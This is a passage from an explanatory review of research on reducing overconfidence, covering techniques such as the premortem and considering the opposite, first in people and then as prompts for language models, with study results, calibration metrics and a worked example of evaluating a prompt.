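| Knew who won, and had to list 2 ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew who won, and had to list 10 ways | 68% |

Students who had to list ten ways a war could have gone differently came up with almost nine on average, yet they became surer that the actual result had been likely. The proposed explanation is that they found the task difficult and concluded that there could not be many such ways. A similar experiment with 56 students gave a similar result. Listing two alternatives did not significantly reduce hindsight bias, so the study is also weak evidence that raising a few objections helps.

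There are serious reasons to doubt the backfire effect. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another researcher found statistically implausible patterns in his data. Journals retracted eight of his papers, including one on feelings of ease in judgments of the past, but not the 2002 paper. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a blog post by the psychologist Uli Schimmack, points out that Sanna's papers contributed nine results to a meta-analysis of this kind of research, all with effects larger than one standard deviation. Schimmack argues that chance is unlikely to explain such large effects and that no one has credibly replicated them. Norbert Schwarz replied that he had no reason to doubt the pattern. He said it fits many other studies, and that the theory predicts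 the direction of the effect but not its size.

The meta-analysis by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) covers 263 studies in which people had to come up with few or many examples or arguments. They found a medium-sized effect on average, but also evidence that publication bias had inflated it, and the true effect could be up to a third smaller. This gives some support to the general idea that people draw conclusions from how hard a task feels, but it is less clear that doing so changes how sure they are. In three later experiments with about 1,000 people acting as eyewitnesses, researchers varied how many reasons or examples participants had to give and found no effect on their confidence.

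Koriat and colleagues' first experiment also suggests that listing many reasons need not be harmful. The researchers asked people for every reason they could find, without setting a target, and people gave about three per question. Someone with no target to meet can stop when she runs out of objections, so she has less cause to take the difficulty of finding more as a sign that she was right.

### Rating every range and guessing twice

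Considering the opposite is awkward for a question such as "How tall is this tower?", because a number has no single opposite. Uriel Haran, Moore and Carey Morewedge instead divided all possible answers into ranges and asked people how likely each was to contain the true figure. Someone might give 5% to heights below 100 metres, 25% to 100–200 metres, 40% to 200–300, 25% to 300–400 and 5% to anything taller. Their 90% range is then 100 to 400 metres, even if they would have said "200 to 300" when asked for a range directly. This method significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments.

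The method may work because it makes people consider heights they would otherwise have ignored. But Walters and colleagues cite research showing that when people divide probability among several options, they tend towards equal shares, especially on unfamiliar subjects. With five ranges, that means 20% each. The form could therefore widen someone's 90% range even if she thought of nothing new. To separate the two explanations, researchers could divide the extreme heights into more ranges. If people then gave the extremes more probability in total, the layout of the form would account for some of the effect. The method also doesn't eliminate overprecision, since Moore and Healy's students were still overprecise when they used a very similar one.

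Guessing twice and taking the average improves the estimate itself. If the true distance between two cities is 1,000 kilometres and a person guesses 800 and then 1,100, the average misses by only 50. If the guesses are 800 and then 900, both are too low, and the average is worse than the second guess. When the two guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average has a mean squared error (1 + *r*)/2 times that of one guess. A correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces the mean squared error by only 10%.

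The second guess therefore helps most when the first guess influences it less. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported in 2008 that averaging the two guesses helped more when people made the second one three weeks later. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a larger benefit when they asked people to assume their first estimate was wrong and think about why before guessing again, which is a form of considering the opposite. Averaging makes an estimate more accurate, but it doesn't show how confident the person should be in it.

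### The premortem and its 30%

The psychologist Gary Klein made the premortem popular with a short article for managers, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). In the procedure it describes, the team first hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. Members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

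In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and asks what went wrong, rather than discussing what might go wrong. Klein supports the method with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 research gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the result doesn't show whether people identified them correctly. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have found the flaw that would have ruined the project, or it may have added three trivial ones. A longer list also doesn't show that the team's confidence is better calibrated,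 since it might lower confidence in a sound plan as much as in a bad one.

Whether premortems produce more reasons may depend on what the alternative is. Two studies have compared them with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one, with 72 participants, the number of reasons did not differ significantly. In the other, with 82 participants and a more complex plan, people gave more reasons in a premortem.

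### What later studies of premortems measured

Some later evidence suggests that premortems produce better reasons. In a 2016 study that Collins describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project on which the exercise was based. This result is much closer to what Klein claimed than the 1989 result was, but it comes from only about twenty teams.

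Most other studies measured confidence. In a 2010 study by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. But no one can say whether the lower or higher confidence was more accurate, because there was no actual lockdown to compare it with.

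In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's plan for handling a security breach. Confidence in the plan fell more among students who imagined that it had failed than among those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The plan had no actual outcome, so the study could not test whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of studies, with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem on their own performance. Depending on the study, others imagined success, imagined the outcome without being steered towards success or failure, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly compared with imagining success. That comparison probably overstates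 the premortem's effect, because imagining success may itself raise confidence.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in overconfidence, but some of their measures could not show this. In part of their work, people rated how well they would do from 0 to 10, and a test score can't be used to judge whether a rating of 7 was too high. People also had the chance to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction, but those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so.

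Gandhi and colleagues' main finding is that people who imagined failing tended to attribute it to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. They treat this as a self-serving bias that the premortem makes worse. In some cases, though, the explanation may be right. An injury to a star player can ruin a good basketball prediction, and thinking of it is a good reason to be less confident. Blaming outside causes is less useful to someone with a health goal, because deciding that the weather will be at fault gives her nothing to change.

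A field test measured the performance of 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed exercises that required planning. They did a short premortem before half of the exercises and used standard military planning before the rest. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to become fixated on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. This suggests that a premortem can improve a plan at least a little, although the test involved few teams. A premortem could help a team in this way without making it better at predicting its chances of success.

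### Missing reasons or silent doubts?

A premortem might help because people think of problems they had overlooked, or because they finally mention problems they already knew about. Klein's best-known example is of the second kind. A team was preparing software for military planners, and one member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem, he said that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

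Someone who criticises the boss's plan in an ordinary meeting may seem disloyal. In a premortem, the boss has already declared the plan a failure, so finding a serious flaw is doing the task well. Considering the opposite doesn't protect critics in this way, but it may not need to. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers had no manager to please when they wrote down their reasons, so their improvement must have come from the reasons they thought of or from the hint that they were too sure.

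Few experiments separate the effect of imagining failure from the effect of making people feel safe to speak up. Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in how much their confidence changed. People can therefore lower their confidence by imagining failure on their own. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the students were discussing a plan for resetting email passwords, so they had little reason to fear speaking up.

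A third reason premortems help may be that people write alone before anyone speaks. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who brainstormed together produced fewer distinct ideas than people who worked separately. A manager might get much of the benefit by collecting written objections before a meeting, without asking anyone to imagine a disaster.

An experiment could test whether premortems work mainly by making it safer to criticise a plan or by helping people think of flaws. Each team would have a leader who openly favours the plan and one member who has been told privately about a serious flaw. Some teams would do a premortem and others would list what might go wrong, and half the teams using each method would submit their reasons anonymously. If people mainly need protection when they criticise the plan, anonymous lists should reveal the planted flaw about as often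 as premortems do. If imagining failure helps people think, premortem teams should also find more flaws that nobody had told them about, even when every list is anonymous.

Making dissent safe can also make it harder to learn from. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore ran premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This protects the people who speak, but it leaves the group with no list of its concerns to compare with what happened. Its members may become more careful about a particular plan without finding out whether their doubts are usually justified.

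## Do the same techniques work on language models?

A developer can add one of these exercises to a model's instructions in a single sentence. The exercises are also easier to test on models than on people. People remember questions they have already answered, but a researcher can ask a model the same question in two separate conversations, one with the exercise and one without. The researcher can also keep the answer fixed and ask only for a new confidence rating, so that a change in accuracy isn't mistaken for better judgment.

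Few researchers have copied the human exercises exactly, and newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested.

### Arguing against the first answer

The simplest approach is to tell a model to think again. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was asked to reconsider its answers to logic questions about formal fallacies, it corrected 98% of its wrong answers but abandoned 83% of its right ones. It switched nearly every answer, as if the request implied a mistake.

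Whether such a prompt helps depends on the model's initial accuracy. If that was *a*, the new accuracy is 0.17*a* + 0.98(1 − *a*). A model that started at 70% would fall to about 41%, and only a model that started below 54% would improve. A user who already knows the answers, and tells the model to think again only when it is wrong, would see nearly every error corrected without losing any correct answers.

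The model's reaction is still informative. In the 70% example, the model would keep only one answer in eight, but about 95% of the answers it kept would be right. A developer could therefore use the model's first answer and take it as a sign of confidence if the model sticks to that answer.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues showed a model its own answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct, because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. They compared this with four other prompts, including a plain request for an answer and a confidence rating. On GPT-4, the new conversation improved on the plain request most consistently, but no prompt was best on every set of questions. The better prompts reduced calibration error, but discrimination stayed close to chance.

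The wording of the prompt also matters. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models' confidence rose by 5.7 points when they were prompted to reason from other people's perspectives, compared with 3 points when they were asked to consider why the opponent could win.

### Weighing every alternative

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a justification for every possible answer to a question before it rated its confidence in its original answer. The six sets of questions covered the tone of reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and common sense. In the baseline, the model listed the most likely answers with their probabilities, without writing justifications first. The original answers stayed fixed, so accuracy could not change.

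Averaged over the six sets, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.04. On one set, however, the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.16.

Li and colleagues also tested variants of their method, which presents the justifications for every answer in several orders and averages the resulting ratings. When they replaced the justifications with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the average AUROC was only 0.72. When they kept the justifications but stopped shuffling their order, it was 0.74. Much of the improvement therefore depended on reading the same arguments in a different order without remembering the first reading, which a person could hardly do.

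Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models rate their confidence in each alternative separately. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though both can't be true. The researchers call this suggestibility, because merely presenting a claim to the model seems to raise its confidence in that claim.

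If the model's total confidence in all the competing answers is above 100%, the correction divides its confidence in the original answer by that total. If the model also gave 30% to 1985, the total would be 150%, and its confidence in 1980 would fall from 60% to 40%. If it gave 60% to 1980 and almost nothing to any other year, its confidence would stay at 60%. The method can therefore lower some ratings more than others. The full version also gives less weight to overlapping alternatives, and averages the result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

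| Method | Qwen3-8B, trivia: calibration error | AUROC | GPT-4.1, hard factual questions: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the answer alone | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| List several guesses with probabilities in one reply | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Rate alternatives separately, then divide | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged with repeated answers | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

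Listing guesses together worked badly, possibly because a model can make the percentages in one reply add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. When it rates each guess separately, the ratings can add up to more than 100%, which reveals the contradiction. However, these results used GPT-4.1's token probabilities, which many models do not provide. With only its written replies, dividing each rating by the total gave a calibration error of 0.21 but an AUROC of 0.61. The adjusted ratings were lower on average, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

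### Listing missing information

Asking people to list what they did not know was one of the more promising exercises, but there is little evidence on whether it helps models. The closest research is on agents that have to decide when to ask a user for missing details. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting confidence ratings from such agents. All three gave ratings that were too high but still useful for ranking tasks by their chance of success.

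A model can sometimes look up information it lacks. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's scientists had rated their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the rating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without web search and 89.3% with it. But the reports print each rating beside its statement, so the model may have just looked up the answers.

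Search did not help when published sources did not state the answer word for word. When Hobor and colleagues let models search before estimating population statistics of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. The experiment was small, with 25 questions from each of four data sets, but it suggests that a model may detect that it lacks information and then fill the gap with something misleading.

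### Looking for the fault in finished work

Kaddour and colleagues ran the closest test to a premortem. In the ordinary review described earlier, a copy of the model judged the finished code. In another version, they told the copy to look for bugs, unusual cases and gaps before giving its estimate. The code was the same in both versions, so the share of tasks completed was too.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
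|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence, bug-finding review | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence on code that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence on code that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

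The exercise reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it lowered GPT's confidence almost equally on code that worked and code that failed. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's confidence more on code that failed, as a useful exercise should. But with only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

In one case the search for bugs clearly helped. An agent had to make a library website display an extra book identifier, but its code failed. The one-line change looked sensible, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer detected that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

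This extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The estimates still had worse Brier scores (0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude) than the outside view described earlier, which uses a model's average success rate as the prediction for every task.

The instructions also did not include the premise that the code had failed, the distinctive part of a premortem. No one has yet properly tested whether a true premortem prompt improves a model's calibration. Such a test would compare "This plan has failed; explain why" with "What might go wrong with this plan?" on plans whose results are known.

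A model may also treat a premortem's statement that the plan has failed as evidence, especially if it is as suggestible as Wang and Stengel-Eskin found, whereas a human team knows that its leader has only imagined the failure. Researchers could reduce this risk by copying the reasons for failure into a new conversation, leaving out the claim that the plan had failed, and asking for the estimate there.

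Thinking about failure can still improve the plan. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that had GPT-5.4 run through a set of checks for possible failures before writing a plan. Across 100 tasks, its plans averaged 1.48 fewer failures, including 0.58 fewer that stay hidden at first. Like the premortems that helped army cadets commit fewer fouls, this is evidence of better planning, not better calibration.

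### Is longer reasoning like reflection?

Reasoning models often question their own conclusions as they work. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better on every measure of calibration and discrimination in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the main tables print identical results for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3.

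On trivia, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (0.03 against 0.08) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.68). The two models were almost equally accurate (82% and 81%), so better accuracy does not explain the advantage.

The researchers then removed parts of the written reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked again for its answer and confidence. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised its calibration error on trivia only from 0.04 to 0.06. Cutting the alternatives and changes of direction, so that only the steps supporting the final answer remained, raised it to 0.16. Accuracy stayed at about 73%. This resembles what Koriat and colleagues found when people listed reasons for and against their answers.

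Other studies found that reasoning makes models overconfident. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models were more confident when they reasoned before choosing an option, and that their confidence rose more when the answer was wrong. This may be partly because, as described earlier, an argument for option C makes the letter C a very likely next token.

Lacombe and colleagues varied how much reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before guessing the climate scientists' labels. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. As the limit rose from zero to 384 tokens, the model's tendency to choose overconfident labels grew from 6% to 21.3%.

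In this experiment, more reasoning led the model to overstate how certain the science was. That error matters to readers, but it is different from overconfidence about the model's own answers, which the experiment did not test. A model could label a statement "very high confidence" while being quite unsure that the scientists had given it that label.

Hobor and colleagues did ask models how uncertain their estimates were. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, but it made the models' ranges relatively wider, so this study does not show confidence rising either.

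These findings can all be true, because the studies compared different things. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason with models that don't, while the other two studies gave the same model more room to reason. When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. A model may benefit from considering a second answer but not from arguing at greater length for its first.

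The type of question also matters. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can show that two answers are equally plausible, which is a reason to be less sure of either.

Calibration error can also fall without the model reflecting on its answers. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the mistakes.

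### Objections that make no difference

A model may write good objections that don't affect the confidence it then states. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models, describes one that explained in detail why it had made an error. When the same model judged answers without being told about the error, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. A developer who read only its explanation would have thought the model unusually self-aware.

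*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that when a model raises doubts and checks them in the same process, it tends to raise doubts that are easy to resolve. It proposes having the agent list its doubts before checking any of them, much as scientists preregister a hypothesis.

Researchers can test whether the content of an objection affects a model's confidence by showing it, for each answer, a serious objection, a trivial one of the same length, or one written for a different question. If its confidence falls by 15 points in every case, the model is responding to the presence of criticism and not to its content. Koriat and colleagues found a similar problem in their volunteers.

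### Methods that people can hardly use

A model can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering its earlier attempts, which a person can't do. Xiong and colleagues compared the confidence GPT-3.5 stated with a single answer to the agreement among five of its answers. Across five sets of questions, using agreement raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73 and reduced calibration error from 0.25 to 0.19. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on school mathematics but reached only 0.66 on professional law.

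Calculation errors tend to vary from one attempt to the next, so disagreement between the answers exposes them. But because every attempt comes from the same training, a model may repeat a misconception each time, and the matching answers will then look like strong evidence that the answer is correct.

Extending the earlier formula for averaging two guesses shows how little additional guesses can help. If the errors of equally accurate guesses have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* guesses has a mean squared error of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of one guess. With a correlation of 0.8, ten guesses reduce this error to 82% of its original size, a hundred reduce it to 80.2%, and no number can reduce it below 80%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin likewise found that sampling 100 answers from Qwen3-8B was barely better than sampling ten, and worse than their combined method, which used only five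 repeated answers and five alternatives.

Models give higher confidence ratings to their own answers than to identical answers from a user, so developers can also present the model's answer as the user's when they ask for a rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that this reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Rescaling doesn't require the model to do anything differently, because software adjusts new ratings using a record of past results. Hobor and colleagues found that models' 95% ranges typically had to be made two to five times as wide.

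A correction that keeps ratings in the same order can't change the AUROC. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the ratings from GPT's ordinary code reviews, the calibration error fell to 0.01, far below the 0.30 with bug-finding, but the ratings were still only slightly better than chance at separating good code from bad. If they fitted the correction to the same 100 tasks, the error on new tasks would probably be higher. Rescaling can also fail when new questions differ from the old ones.

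*CaliDist* (2026) describes a more selective correction. The method adds plausible but irrelevant information to a question, then adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its answer and confidence change. If two answers start with the same confidence, the method can therefore lower it more for the less stable one.

The last method uses the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text, rather than its words. Researchers can record activations for questions with known answers and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. People have no comparable way to read the state of their own brains. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related approach by Sabrina Mielke and others, who trained a small additional network to predict how confident a chatbot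 should sound.

A probe could detect uncertainty that a model's stated confidence leaves out, but it requires access to the model's internals, and each new model requires a new probe. It also can't detect a false belief that produces the same activations as a true one. Internal access has not always helped much. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, methods that used internal information such as token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.522 for methods that used only text.

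### Testing a prompt on new questions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's confidence ratings improve when it first lists reasons its answer might be wrong. She collects 400 questions with known answers, including easy ones on which the model may already be well calibrated, and splits them randomly into two halves. The model answers every question once. In separate conversations, she then asks how confident it is in those answers, with and without the prompt to list reasons.

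She uses the first half only to work out a correction for the ordinary ratings. In that half, the model was right on 72% of the answers it gave 90% confidence and 48% of those it gave 80%, so she changes ratings of 90% to 72% and ratings of 80% to 48%.

On the second half, the model gets 120 of 200 questions right. Without the prompt, it gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 80% to the other 100, of which 50 are right. The table shows two possible results of adding the prompt. In result A, the model gives 70% to the first group and 60% to the second. In result B, it groups the answers differently, giving 80% to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 50% to the other 100, of which 40 are right.

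| Ratings on the second half | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 85% | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.60 |
| Without the prompt, rescaled | 60% | 0.02 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| With the prompt, result A | 65% | 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.60 |
| With the prompt, result B | 65% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.71 |

Average confidence and calibration error are the same in A and B, so a study that reported only those measures would make them look equally good. In result A, the prompt lowers every rating by 20 points. This improves calibration, but rescaling improves it slightly more and doesn't require the model to write anything. In result B, confidence falls by about 16 points on right answers and 26 on wrong ones, so the prompt has helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling could not do.

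The developer should also check that result B isn't due to luck. She can draw 200 questions at random from the second half, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference in Brier score between the prompt and the rescaled ratings. If the prompt does better in nearly all of several thousand such draws, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Finally, she can let the model change its answers after listing the objections. If it corrects 12 of its 80 wrong answers but abandons 18 of its 120 right ones, accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. In that case, she should keep the original answers and use the objections only to set the confidence.
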